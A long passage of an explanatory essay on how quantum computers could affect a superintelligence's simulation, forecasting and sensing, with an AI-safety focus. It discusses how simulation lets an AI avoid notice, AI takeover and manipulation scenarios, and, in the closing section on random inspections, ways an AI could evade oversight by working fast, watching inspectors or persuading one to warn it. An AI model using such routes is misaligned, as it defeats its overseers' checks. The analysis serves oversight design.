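Better simulation could speed up the search for catalysts, batteries and medicines, but also for dangerous materials and molecules. It matters for AI safety mainly because it could replace some experiments. An AI that runs experiments has to obtain materials and equipment, usually needs people to help, and has to wait for the results. Each of these steps gives someone a chance to notice what it is doing. A simulation leaves fewer traces outside the computer it runs on.

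A quantum computer might add only a little to this. For example, if a superintelligence with classical computers needed four rounds of laboratory tests to develop a material, a quantum computer might reduce that to three. Other people would then have three chances to notice the work instead of four. The reduction would be larger for strongly correlated materials or for processes driven by light.

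People who study AI risk disagree about how far a superintelligence could get without experiments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2008 that people greatly underestimate how much an ideal reasoner could infer from very little data. On this view, the physical laws that govern molecules are already known, and a century of published experiments supplies most of the remaining facts. A sufficiently intelligent designer could then succeed on the first attempt, or close to it, by choosing designs whose behavior is easy to predict. Engineers do something similar when they build a bridge without first building trial versions.

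In 2023, however, a computational physicist who writes as titotal argued that knowing the laws of quantum mechanics is not enough, because solving the equations exactly for anything large would take an impossible amount of computing, and the usual approximations make errors that are hard to predict. Even a very intelligent AI would therefore have to test its designs, find out where its approximations had failed, and try again.

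A large quantum computer would partly weaken the second argument. It could remove much of the error in the energies of a few dozen important electrons. But a human cell has around 10¹⁴ atoms, and their behaviour depends on which molecules are present, where they are and how they move. A quantum computer doesn't supply those facts, and it would be far too slow to simulate the whole cell. Even for FeMoco, the standard models leave out most of the surrounding protein. The case for doing without experiments is therefore stronger for a small catalyst or a pure crystal than for anything that has to work inside a living body.

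Even a perfect simulation produces only a design, which someone or something would still have to synthesise, check against the intended structure, and manufacture in quantity. There may be no practical way to make a molecule, even if it is stable. As simulation improves, with or without quantum computers, safety measures that rely on noticing a long series of failed experiments would become less reliable. Controls on synthesis and manufacturing would keep more of their value because those steps would still be necessary.

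## Simulating weather, engineering and other classical systems

Much of what an AI might want to simulate is classical, meaning that physicists can ignore quantum effects in it, as they can for weather, aircraft and power grids. Mazeika asked whether the exponential speedups carry over to complex systems of this kind. They do for some systems with linear equations, in which doubling the cause doubles the effect. Weather and most fluid flows have nonlinear equations, and nobody has found an exponential speedup for turbulent flows. Economies and societies have no agreed equations to solve.

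### A billion grid points in 30 qubits

To simulate the air around a wing, a classical computer divides space into a grid and stores a few numbers for each point, such as pressure and wind speed. Thirty qubits have 2³⁰ amplitudes, or about 1.07 billion, so they can hold one number for each point in a billion-point grid. Researchers call this amplitude encoding.

Suppose a grid has four points, with values 1, 2, 2 and 4. Two qubits can store them. The squared amplitudes have to add up to one, so the computer divides each value by 5 (the square root of 1 + 4 + 4 + 16) and gets amplitudes of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8.

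A measurement then gives the label of a single grid point, here the fourth with 64% probability, and destroys the rest. On the billion-point grid, each run yields just one 30-bit label. As with HHL, recovering the whole answer would take at least a billion runs, which cancels the gain.

A user can still recover a single average. The mixing step from Bernstein and Vazirani's puzzle gives the outcome 00 an amplitude of half the sum of the four original amplitudes, here 0.9. Over many runs, the measurement gives 00 about 81% of the time, and a user who knows the divisor can calculate the average, 2.25, from that frequency. If the squared amplitudes represent energy, the share of the total energy in a region is even easier to find, because it is the probability that the measurement gives a location in that region.

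Local details are much harder to get. Tomorrow's temperature in one town would be stored as one amplitude among a billion, with a typical size of about 1/33,000. Even the best quantum estimation methods would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate it.

Weather forecasts also start from measured data, which the quantum computer has to load again for every run. At the gigabit per second that Hoefler and colleagues allow, loading a billion 32-bit numbers takes 32 seconds. In that time their classical chip could advance a billion-point simulation by more than 17,000 steps, assuming 1,000 multiplications per point and step. Cecile, van Hülst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantum Algorithms for Computational Fluid Dynamics* that compact storage alone doesn't guarantee an advantage. The starting state also has to be easy to prepare, and the answer has to be short.

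### Masses and springs

Babbush, Berry and colleagues (2023) found in *Exponential quantum speedup in simulating coupled classical oscillators* that classical systems of masses joined by springs meet these conditions. Such systems can also model vibrating molecules, mechanical structures, and circuits of capacitors and inductors.

Their method gives each mass an amplitude proportional to its velocity times the square root of its mass, and each spring an amplitude proportional to its stretch times the square root of its stiffness. The squared amplitudes are proportional to the kinetic energy of each mass and the energy stored in each spring. Without friction, the total energy stays constant, as the total probability of a quantum state does. With these amplitudes, Newton's equations for the springs become Schrödinger's equation, the law for how quantum states change, which a quantum computer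 can simulate efficiently.

One mass on one spring needs only one qubit. If the mass starts out moving through its rest position, measuring the qubit gives 0 (kinetic energy) with probability 1. A quarter of a cycle later, all the energy is in the spring, and the measurement gives 1 with probability 1.

For 2ⁿ masses, the running time grows only as a power of n and almost in proportion to the simulated time. This holds under four conditions:

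- A short program can calculate any mass or spring stiffness on request, so nobody has to load a list of them.
- Each mass connects to only a few others.
- The starting state is easy to prepare, for example one moving mass with all the others at rest.
- The simulated time is short compared with the number of masses.

The output is a global quantity, such as the fraction of energy that is kinetic. Estimating it to within 1% takes on the order of a hundred runs.

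Babbush and colleagues also proved that classical computers cannot match this in general. Their example is a network of masses and springs shaped like two trees, each of which branches n times, with the tips of one joined at random to the tips of the other. A push to the mass at the root of the first tree sends energy through the network. After a time that grows only as a power of n, the root of the second tree carries a noticeable share of that energy, so measuring the quantum state soon reveals where that root is. A classical program that explores the network spring by spring finds nothing in the middle to indicate which springs lead to the second root, so the number of lookups it needs grows exponentially with n.

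That proof treats the network as a black box, but a superintelligence might be able to study the program that generates it. A second result shows that a programmer can rewrite any quantum computation as a problem about masses and springs. If a superintelligence found a fast classical method for all such networks, it could use that method to do everything a quantum computer does efficiently, and would not need a quantum computer.

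The hard networks are artificial, however, because their springs link masses in patterns that don't fit into ordinary space. In a bridge or an aircraft, each part pulls only on its neighbours, and a disturbance spreads at a limited speed. After time t it has reached about t³ masses in three dimensions, so a classical computer needs about t⁴ steps to follow it, while a quantum computer needs about t. This is a large polynomial speedup. Babbush and colleagues describe it more cautiously as better than quadratic, and they leave it to later work to find a practical application that meets all the conditions.

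*Quantum Simulation of Coupled Harmonic Oscillators* (2026) reports a first small implementation in which the amount of computation grew at the predicted rate. The implementation used classical data processing to prepare the starting state, so it did not test the whole method.

### Turning nonlinear equations into linear ones

Linear equations describe springs only while the vibrations are small. The equations for flowing air and water are nonlinear because the flow carries its own velocity along, which introduces products of velocities. Quantum operations act linearly on amplitudes, so they can't multiply amplitudes together directly.

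Carleman linearisation, a much older mathematical technique, gets around this by treating each product as a new unknown. Take an object slowing down in a fluid, with drag that depends partly on its speed v and partly on v²:

dv/dt = −v − rv²

The number r is the strength of the nonlinear part. The powers of v obey similar equations:

d(v²)/dt = −2v² − 2rv³
d(v³)/dt = −3v³ − 3rv⁴

If v, v², v³ and so on count as separate unknowns, every equation is linear, but the list never ends. The user has to cut it off somewhere and drop the next power. For an object that starts at speed 1, this gives the following speeds at time 2:

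| Equations kept | Weak nonlinearity (r = 0.5) | Strong nonlinearity (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| 2 | 0.077 | −0.099 |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.306 |
| 4 | 0.091 | −0.394 |
| Exact answer | 0.094 | 0.050 |

Each extra equation makes the answer more accurate when the nonlinearity is weak but less accurate when it is strong, even though nothing dramatic happens to the object being simulated.

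For a grid, the unknowns include every product of values at different points. Keeping products of up to four values on a billion-point grid gives about 10³⁶ unknowns, far too many for any classical computer, but about 120 qubits can hold them. A quantum algorithm such as HHL can then solve the system of linear equations.

In *Efficient quantum algorithm for dissipative nonlinear differential equations*, Liu, Kolden and colleagues (2020) proved that this works under certain conditions. These depend on a number R, the strength of the nonlinearity and any outside forcing relative to dissipation, the linear friction that damps the motion. In the example above, R equals r. If R is below 1, the running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of grid values and roughly with the square of the simulated time. The solution also must not fade away, because a quantum computer takes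 longer to pick out a faint signal. Without outside forcing, every solution with R below 1 fades exponentially, so the method suits systems with continued outside forcing.

### Why chaos is hard for quantum computers

Liu and colleagues also proved that, for some equations with R of at least √2, the running time of any quantum algorithm grows exponentially with the simulated time. *Limitations for Quantum Algorithms to Solve Turbulent and Chaotic Systems* (Lewis, Eidenbenz and colleagues, 2023) lowered the threshold to 1, which closes the gap between the two results.

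Both proofs use the fact that no quantum operation can make two states easier to tell apart. If two states have an overlap of 1 − ε, where ε is tiny, telling them apart takes at least about 1/ε copies. But a strongly nonlinear system can drive two nearly identical starting points apart exponentially fast. An algorithm that turned each starting state into the correct final state would make the difference obvious, so it must use at least about 1/ε copies of the starting state. Doubling the simulated time roughly squares the number of copies needed.

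Exponential separation of nearby paths is also what defines chaos. Lewis and colleagues therefore extended the result to chaotic systems, including turbulent flows, under mild conditions on the coordinates and on how fast the solution grows. A classical computer escapes this limit because it can copy its numbers freely and store them with more digits. (The errors in the starting measurements also grow, but that is a separate problem, and it affects both kinds of computer.)

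The theorem does not rule out all quantum speedups. It applies to algorithms that output the whole solution as a quantum state, and a user who wants only the average speed of a flow may not need to resolve the turbulence. It is also a worst-case result, and individual cases can be easier. Liu and colleagues found that Carleman linearisation still converged for a simple one-dimensional fluid equation with R of about 44, and Lewis and colleagues found that it worked for a smoothly decaying solution with R of about 1,300. Polynomial speedups also remain possible.

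### Estimates for ships and aircraft

Engineers describe a flow by its Reynolds number, the ratio of inertia to viscosity. The flow is smooth below about 1,000 and turbulent above about 10,000. The number of steps needed to simulate every eddy grows with the cube of the Reynolds number, which limits today's supercomputers to Reynolds numbers of about 10,000. The flow around a full-size ship has a Reynolds number of around a billion.

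*Detailed assessment of calculating drag force with quantum computers* (Penuel, Katabarwa and colleagues, 2024) estimates what a quantum computer would need to calculate the drag on a sphere, as a first step towards doing so for ship hulls. The team applied Carleman linearisation to the lattice Boltzmann method, which models a fluid as particles that hop between grid points and collide. They multiplied the number of logical qubits by the number of T gates (a resource-intensive operation, like the Toffoli gate) and got between 10²¹ and 10³⁹, for Reynolds numbers from 10 to 100 million.

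The easiest of these cases has 640,000 grid points and about 570 time steps, which a laptop could simulate in minutes. A quantum computer with a million logical qubits, performing one T gate every microsecond, would take about 30 years to run the same simulation.

The rate at which the required computation grows is a more serious problem than its size. Penuel and colleagues found that it rises with the Reynolds number to the power of 2.69, only slightly better than the power of 3 for a classical computer. A quantum computer needs few extra qubits to store a finer grid, but a finer grid also needs shorter time steps, because an effect may not cross more than one grid cell per step. Their grid for a full-size ship has about 2.6 × 10²⁴ points, which 82 qubits could label, but the simulation would need 4.3 billion time steps. The exponential saving in memory therefore becomes only a small polynomial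 saving overall. Even at a Reynolds number of 100 million, the saving is a factor of about 300, ignoring constant factors.

It is also unclear whether the answer would be right, because the theorem that guarantees the accuracy of the linearised equations covers only about a ten-thousandth of the first time step.

A team from the quantum computing company PsiQuantum and Airbus designed a better algorithm, which avoids the shortest time steps. *An end-to-end quantum algorithm for nonlinear fluid dynamics with bounded quantum advantage* (Jennings, Korzekwa and colleagues, 2025) proves that its speedup is at most quadratic in the number of grid points. In two dimensions, the team estimates that the computation needed to find a bulk average grows with the Reynolds number to the power of 1.94, against 2.25 classically. At a Reynolds number of 1,000, that reduces the computation by a factor of about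 nine, far too little to make up for slow quantum hardware. For drag, which depends only on the flow at the surface, the computation grows slightly faster with the quantum method than with the classical one.

Jennings and colleagues also saw the failure in the right-hand column of the table above. Keeping more equations increased the error once the Reynolds number exceeded about 100 in one dimension, or at least ten times that in two. They expect a higher threshold in three dimensions, but the flows that matter to aircraft designers are far more turbulent.

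Some methods that avoid Carleman linearisation adjust a short quantum circuit until its amplitudes match the flow, as in training a quantum neural network. Cecile and colleagues studied samples of a turbulent flow from a database of detailed classical simulations. They report that the number of adjustable settings grew with the number of grid points to the power of 0.52, compared with 0.65 for a classical compression method. Ignoring constants, the circuit would need about a fifteenth as many settings as the classical method on a billion-point grid. The researchers call their estimates of the computing resources required preliminary, partly because the estimates leave out the nonlinear terms. Experiments on real quantum processors have so far covered simple cases such as steady flow, sound waves and a decaying vortex.

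These estimates may improve a great deal. Penuel and colleagues note that the number of T gates needed for some chemistry calculations fell by a factor of up to a billion as the algorithms matured. But a quantum computer would also have to outperform classical approximations. Engineers usually use approximate turbulence models rather than simulating every eddy, and a superintelligence could train much better surrogate models on classical chips.

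### Averaging over many random runs

When a model includes chance, analysts often run it many times with random inputs and average the results. This is called the Monte Carlo method, and banks, epidemiologists and military planners use it. Its error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so reducing the error to 1% takes about 10,000 runs, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about a million.

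A quantum computer can do better with amplitude estimation. It runs the model on a superposition of all the random inputs and marks those that lead to, say, a bankruptcy. Each repetition of the steps of Grover's algorithm rotates the state by an angle that depends on the probability of bankruptcy, and phase estimation measures that angle. The error is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so an error of 1% takes on the order of 100 runs and 0.1% on the order of 1,000. This works for almost any model that a computer can run, including chaotic ones. Lewis and colleagues cite a quadratic speedup of this kind for simulating how turbulent fluids mix.

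The overheads are the same as for search. If a quantum run takes 60 million times as long as a classical one, as in the annealing example, the two methods break even when the user wants an error of about one part in 60 million. Against 1,000 classical cores, the break-even error is about one part in 60 billion. Some physics calculations might need such precision, but a forecast of inflation or war would not, because errors in the model would be much larger.

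Simulating rare disasters looks more promising. To find a one-in-a-trillion event, a classical computer needs about a trillion runs and a quantum computer needs only about a million. But with the same slowdown, the quantum computer would be faster than a single classical core only for events with a probability below about 3 in 10¹⁶.

### Economies and societies

Liu and colleagues give the example of an epidemic in a city of ten million people. The model divides the population into susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered, and its equations are nonlinear because new infections depend on the number of infected people times the number of susceptible people. With rates estimated for the early spread of COVID-19, R is 0.956, just under the limit. To get this value, they had to assume that each day the city vaccinates more than 19% of the people who are still susceptible.

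A laptop can solve this model instantly, since it tracks only four numbers. The quantum algorithm could help only with a much larger version, such as one covering a huge number of connected places. Even then, faster computation wouldn't remove the main difficulty in forecasting an epidemic, which is that the infection rate changes when people get frightened, stay at home or lose patience. In these equations, the rate is fixed.

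Economies and societies are even harder to simulate. A model of a bridge can start from well-tested laws, but economists disagree about which equations describe a recession, and no one has equations for an election or a coup. Solving the wrong equations faster on a quantum computer would still give wrong answers. People also react to predictions about themselves. For example, savers who expect a bank run can start one by withdrawing their money. Thirty-three qubits have enough amplitudes to hold one number for every person on Earth, but someone would have to know those numbers and the rules for how they change.

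A superintelligence might build far better models of people than social scientists have, but a quantum computer would add little to them. The superintelligence would most likely learn the models from data, as language models learn to predict text, and it would train and run them on classical chips because quantum hardware is very slow at that kind of work.

### Simulating the world in order to control it

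Some people fear that an AI could simulate the world in enough detail to test its plans and pick one that nobody could stop. A quantum computer would run most such simulations more slowly than a data centre would, and it wouldn't supply the accurate model of how people and institutions behave, or the current data about them, that the AI would need. The readout problem offers little protection, however, because the AI might need only one number from each simulation, the chance that the plan succeeds.

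Keeping quantum computers away from an AI would therefore do little to prevent this. It would be more effective to restrict the AI's access to detailed personal data, to the classical chips that run its models, and to large numbers of people on whom it could test its predictions. No theorem rules out a fast quantum algorithm for averages in turbulent flow. Such an algorithm would matter a great deal for aircraft design and perhaps for climate modelling, but it would not help an AI predict what a government will do next.

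## Forecasting when information is missing

A forecast can fail because the forecaster can't do the calculation or doesn't have the facts. Mazeika's chess player, who can't see half the board, has the second problem. Quantum computers help with some calculations, but no computer can work out facts from data that don't contain them. Quantum devices can sometimes help collect the missing facts, though, by getting more information from each measurement.

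### Why computing can't replace missing facts

Information theory measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. Let X be the outcome, Y the available data and Z the forecast. If the computer that produces Z has nothing to go on except Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

By the data-processing inequality, processing can preserve or lose the information the data contain about the outcome, but it can't add to it. The type of computer makes no difference, because a classical computer with enough time could produce any forecast that a quantum computer could.

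Suppose an AI can see one bit, and someone else secretly tosses a fair coin to get another. The outcome is the exclusive-or of the two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If the visible bit is 0, the outcome equals the coin, and if it is 1, the outcome is the opposite of the coin. Both outcomes are equally likely in either case, so knowing the visible bit doesn't help the AI, and every possible forecast is right half the time. Seeing the coin too would raise its accuracy to 100%. If the coin came up 0 in 60% of tosses, the best possible forecast would be right 60% of the time, and making it would take very little computation.

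If half of a chessboard were hidden, a quantum computer could represent every possible arrangement of that half in superposition, and it might find the move that does best on average in fewer steps than a classical computer. But interference couldn't single out the actual arrangement, because nothing in the calculation distinguishes it from the others.

The inequality does not rule out recovering facts that the data contain but that are hard to extract. For example, if a quantum computer can break the encryption on an intercepted message, it could turn useless data into useful data.

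A quantum computer also can't get extra facts by packing them into its amplitudes. Ten qubits have 1,024 amplitudes, but by Holevo's bound, measuring n qubits yields at most n bits. If someone sends a random 20-bit message using ten qubits, the receiver has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of identifying it correctly. Sending ten of the bits as ordinary bits and having the receiver guess the other ten works just as well. Each square of a chessboard can be empty or hold one of twelve kinds of piece, so describing any arrangement of 32 hidden squares takes 119 bits, and therefore at least 119 qubits.

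Even a quantum computer that can look at the hidden bits may have to look many times. One example is finding the parity of N hidden bits, which is whether the number of 1s is odd. With two bits, this is the exclusive-or. A classical computer has to look at every bit. A quantum computer needs N/2 looks, and with fewer it does no better than a coin toss.

This is because the probability of answering "odd" after T looks is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the bits, as in the Aaronson–Ambainis theorem. If 2T is less than N, every term of the polynomial leaves out at least one bit. Flipping that bit changes the parity but not the term, so over all possible inputs the answer is uncorrelated with the parity. A quantum look also requires boxes that the computer can query in superposition, and it can't query a paper in a locked drawer or a decision in somebody's head at all.

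### Chaos and better measurements

Having nearly all the facts may not be enough either. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error starts at e and doubles once in every period d, it reaches the largest tolerable error, E, after a time

T = d × log₂(E/e)

Suppose the error in forecasting a drifting object's position doubles every hour, and an error of 32 metres is tolerable. Someone who knows the starting position to within a metre can forecast five hours ahead. Measuring it to within a millimetre extends the forecast to about 15 hours, and to within a thousandth of a millimetre, to about 25. Each thousandfold improvement in precision adds only about ten doubling times, which here is ten hours.

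In *You can't predict a game of pinball*, AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, gives a more extreme example. It calculates that the uncertainty in a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the round obstacles. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom grows to the size of the obstacles. Nobody can launch a ball with an error smaller than an atom, so no intelligence could predict the thirteenth bounce.

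A faster computer doesn't change any of the three numbers in the formula. It could only finish the calculation sooner, and quantum computers are poorly suited to simulating chaotic systems anyway.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

According to the formula, a forecaster could predict as far ahead as desired by measuring precisely enough. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this is not true of the atmosphere.

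Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains the argument using a weather model that divides the air into boxes and treats each box as uniform. Suppose the model gives good forecasts for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes removes some errors, but the rest are in smaller whirls of air, where they double twice as fast, so the forecast gains only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and infinitely many halvings give only 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days. In terms of the formula, d shrinks along with e. Lorenz wrote that the range of a forecast "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error."

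This is a predictability limit, a time beyond which a forecast has no skill, however much computing power it uses. When Palmer wrote, nobody had proved that the equations of fluid flow have such a limit. Lorenz's model was also very simple. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to it is that it combines an equation for two-dimensional flow with a particular distribution of energy across large and small whirls. The modern estimates therefore come from full weather models.

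In those models, tiny errors grow fastest in thunderstorms and other areas of rising, moist air. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes how the clouds in two nearly identical forecasts lose all resemblance within 6 to 12 hours. Waves in the air then carry the differences outwards, and after about two weeks even the largest weather patterns differ.

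A 2019 study led by Fuqing Zhang estimated how much weather forecasts could improve. Penn State reported that reliable forecasts then reached nine to ten days ahead in the middle latitudes. *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020) puts the possible gain at five days at most, given a nearly perfect model and a tenth of the present error in the starting data. The meteorologists Žagar and Szunyogh, who wrote the comments, doubted the study's methods. Simulations that represent storms in more detail put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

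AI weather models have complicated the picture, because some of them behave as if there were no limit. Selz and Craig started several forecasts from almost identical conditions, made the initial differences up to a thousand times smaller than today's measurement errors, and recorded how long the forecasts took to drift apart. In ICON, a physics-based model, each reduction bought less extra time once the differences were below about 10% of today's errors. The AI models disagreed with ICON and with one another:

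| Model | Limit implied by its behaviour |
|---|---|
| ICON | 12 to 13 days |
| GraphCast, on graphics chips | about 15 days |
| NeuralGCM, on graphics chips | about 17 days |
| NeuralGCM, on ordinary processors | none |
| Pangu-Weather and Aurora | none |

The limits in GraphCast and NeuralGCM came from numerical noise, mostly rounding errors on the chips, not storms. That is why NeuralGCM's limit disappeared when Selz and Craig ran the model on a different type of processor. Selz and Craig trust the physics-based model more on this question.

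*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the missing limit to the training data. These data leave out small, fast motions, so an AI model learns the average effect of a thunderstorm without learning how errors in it spread. Pangu-Weather has four versions with different time steps. With 24-hour steps, its forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days. With 1-hour steps, small errors grew in a way much closer to physics-based models, but the forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days.

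Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained models to run the weather backwards, which remained useful for 6.5 days into the past. That should be practically impossible in a system with friction, which suggests that AI models learn a smoother atmosphere than the real one. Newer models that produce a range of forecasts have part of the same problem. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models. They found that errors spread from small scales to large ones, as they should, but that the models reproduced the rapid early growth poorly.

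The main evidence against a two-week limit comes from Vonich and Hakim's *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025). They adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast forecasts for 2020 until the forecasts matched the weather that followed. The adjustments were about the size of ordinary measurement errors, but they cut the average ten-day error by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days. Vonich and Hakim conclude that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns may be much more predictable than Lorenz thought, and that small-scale errors may hardly affect them.

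But Vonich and Hakim calculated those starting conditions from the same weather that the forecasts were meant to predict, so the data already contained information about the outcome. Some of the adjustments probably also compensated for GraphCast's own faults. When they gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. The 21% drop suggests that part of the improvement is real. They say nobody yet knows how to find such starting conditions in time for a real forecast.

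If they are right, a superintelligence might one day forecast large weather patterns a month ahead, but it would need to know the current state of the atmosphere better. Forecasters already have plenty of computing speed. Chen and colleagues note that trained AI models run 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast as physics-based ones, but that speed has not produced reliable daily forecasts for the third week.

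### Can chaos stop a superintelligence?

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos limits what any intelligence can do. They are responding to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's idea that a mind that knew every force and position could calculate the whole future. Such a mind would need perfect measurements, which quantum uncertainty rules out. Extra intelligence therefore has diminishing returns when success depends on predicting a chaotic system in detail.

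*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) applies this to stories about AI takeover. In one story, an AI in a sealed computer says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, which sets off a chain of events that ends with the AI controlling deadly factories. AI Impacts calls this ridiculous because the chain would at some point pass through something nobody can predict.

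The human brain may also be unpredictable in this way. Individual neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, and errors in predicting them typically grow severalfold in less than a second. Heninger and Johnson of AI Impacts argue that even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would therefore soon stop matching the original. If they're right, a superintelligence couldn't find the perfect way to manipulate someone by trying out sentences on a simulation of that person. They concede that how the brain behaves as a whole is partly an open question, and that the general statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path isn't.

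That concession matters a great deal for manipulation. If an AI asks a million people for a favour, and each independently has a 1% chance of agreeing, about 10,000 will agree, give or take a few hundred, even if no computer could predict which ones. One reader who discussed *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on the forum LessWrong made the related point that many people are already very good at manipulating others without being superintelligent.

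Other readers objected that intelligence is mostly about getting results, and prediction is only one way to do that. People can't forecast the weather a month ahead, so they build houses that keep out whatever weather comes. A good pinball player keeps the ball away from the parts of the table where its path becomes chaotic. An AI could likewise choose plans that don't depend on anything unpredictable. If one plan works only when a hidden coin shows heads and another only when it shows tails, the AI can look for a third that works either way, even if that plan is slower or costs more.

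An AI could also steer a chaotic system instead of predicting it, because small pushes can have large effects in such a system. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, two rods joined end to end that swing chaotically. Shaking it rapidly can hold it upright, in a predictable position. The post also argues that people have achieved a great deal in the same chaotic world, so the argument from chaos would work against a superintelligence only if people had already found nearly all the regularities there are to find.

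Steering a system, however, takes continual contact with it. Each time the error doubles, a controller loses about one bit of knowledge about the system. For each independent way in which errors grow, it therefore needs to gain at least one new bit per doubling time and act on it. AI Impacts makes a similar point about the weather, which people can influence slightly by seeding clouds, but only if they adjust what they do every day. One LessWrong reader suggested that if an AI needs repeated conversations to keep someone under its influence, a stay in the countryside without a phone might break that influence. Opponents who observe and react more often can also undo an AI's steering.

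The critics seem right that chaos would not protect people from a superintelligence. Missing information is a handicap only if the other side has it, and people face the same chaos with less ability to plan around it. Poker players can't see one another's cards, yet AI programs beat top professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017 and 2019. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman suggested that people helped by narrower AI systems might match a superintelligence, but AI Impacts itself doubts this. Heninger and Johnson are still right that chaos rules out plans that start with a single action and then run for months without correction.

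### Learning more from the same measurements

Quantum technology can supply some missing facts by improving measurements. An ordinary instrument turns a quantum signal into a few numbers, which can destroy most of the information in the signal. A quantum computer that receives the signal before it is measured can avoid some of that loss. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because turning the signal into numbers is itself a form of processing, and the quantum computer receives the signal before that step.

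Measuring quantum states in pairs, the technique mentioned earlier for machine learning, gives information about properties that can't be measured together on a single copy. A qubit has three basic properties, X, Y and Z, each of which comes out as +1 or −1 when measured. Measuring one randomises the other two, so a laboratory that measures one copy at a time has to choose which property to measure on each copy. With two copies, a single joint measurement gives the product of the two X values, the product of the two Y values and the product of the two Z values. Repeating this on fresh pairs shows the size of each property's average value, but not whether it is positive or negative.

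For n qubits there are 4ⁿ combinations of such properties. Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2021) prove in *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* that finding the strength of one combination, chosen after the experiments are over, can take about 2ⁿ experiments if the resulting states are measured separately, but only a fixed number if they are measured in pairs. They also tested the paired method on a Google processor, using up to 40 qubits to hold two copies of a 20-qubit state. Despite the processor's noise, the method needed far fewer experiments than the theoretical minimum for separate measurements.

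In another test, the team used two types of physical process, only one of which obeyed a certain symmetry in time. A machine-learning program given data from the joint method sorted the processes correctly without being told that there were two types. The same program failed with data from ordinary measurements, even with twice as many measurements. In both tests, the quantum processor produced the states and processes being studied, so the team avoided the difficult step of bringing in a quantum signal from outside.

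More recent work deals with ordinary signals, such as radio waves and weak magnetic fields. Quantum sensing without a computer typically gives a quadratic improvement. Averaging over a million separate probes reduces the error to about a thousandth of a single probe's, while entangling the probes could in principle reduce it to a millionth. In a chaotic system, that thousandfold gain would extend a forecast by ten error-doubling times. It would extend weather forecasts by much less, because returns diminish once errors fall below a tenth of today's.

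For some questions, adding a little quantum computing to a sensor exponentially reduces the number of measurements needed. In *Exponential quantum advantage for learning signals with a single qubit*, Kannan, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) consider a signal that pushes a sensor by a random amount each time. If the possible pushes follow a pattern of fine ripples, a conventional sensor blurs the ripples together, and the number of measurements needed to detect them grows exponentially with their fineness. With one controllable qubit attached to the sensor, the number grows only in proportion to their fineness.

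Kannan and colleagues built such a sensor from an aluminium cavity and a superconducting qubit. For the finest ripples they tried, it could tell two signals apart with 70% accuracy after about 100 measurements. Any conventional sensor of the same kind would need ten million times as many with the same energy. A conventional sensor could match this performance with only polynomially more energy. That may often be acceptable, but not if a stronger probe would damage a sample or reveal that someone is measuring.

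The researchers have only simulated practical uses. In one simulation, a receiver with three qubits identified which of 64 symbols a weak wireless signal carried, using about 10,000 times fewer measurements than a classical receiver. In another, a similar method found the direction of a stream of hypothetical dark-matter particles. A superintelligence with such receivers might pick up transmissions too faint for ordinary ones, although it would still have to decrypt most of them.

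These methods also have limits. In *Quantum Computing Enhanced Sensing*, Allen, Machado and colleagues (2025) describe a way to detect a weak oscillating field of unknown strength and frequency. Their method outperforms earlier ones by feeding the signal into a quantum algorithm, and they prove that no method can be faster. The minimum time, which they call the Grover–Heisenberg limit, would also apply to a superintelligence.

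An advantage in sensing may arrive earlier than most other uses of quantum computers because, as *Quantum Computational Sensing* (Khan, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) points out, it requires much less hardware than an advantage in pure computation. Kannan and colleagues needed only one qubit, without error correction. Rules that apply only to large quantum computers would miss such small devices.

Better sensors help only with facts that leave a physical trace within their reach. They might reveal the structure of a molecule, a tunnel under a building or a faint radio signal, but not a decision that nobody has made yet or what a government would do in a crisis that hasn't happened. They also mostly can't reveal human intentions. Quantum magnetometers can already record brain activity from sensors close to the scalp, but that is very different from knowing what someone plans to do. A superintelligence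 would learn far more about people's intentions from their emails, purchases and conversations, which it could analyse on classical chips.

### Secrecy and random inspections

No computer can predict a fair coin, and people who oversee an AI can use this. Suppose that each morning inspectors decide at random whether to examine the AI's work that day, with a 10% chance that they do. Past inspections don't help the AI predict the next one, even if it has a quantum computer. A forbidden project that takes ten days has a 35% chance of escaping inspection, and one that takes thirty days has a 4% chance.

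However, a one-day project escapes inspection 90% of the time, so the method is much weaker against an AI that works quickly. It also fails if the AI can see the inspectors' calendar, notice them logging in, or persuade one of them to warn it. An AI that lacks information can often get it, such as by asking a question, running a small test or paying someone to look. Keeping an AI ignorant therefore works only when combined with limits on what it can observe, whom it can contact and how much it can do between checks. Those limits should cover quantum sensors, including small ones.

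## Breaking encryption

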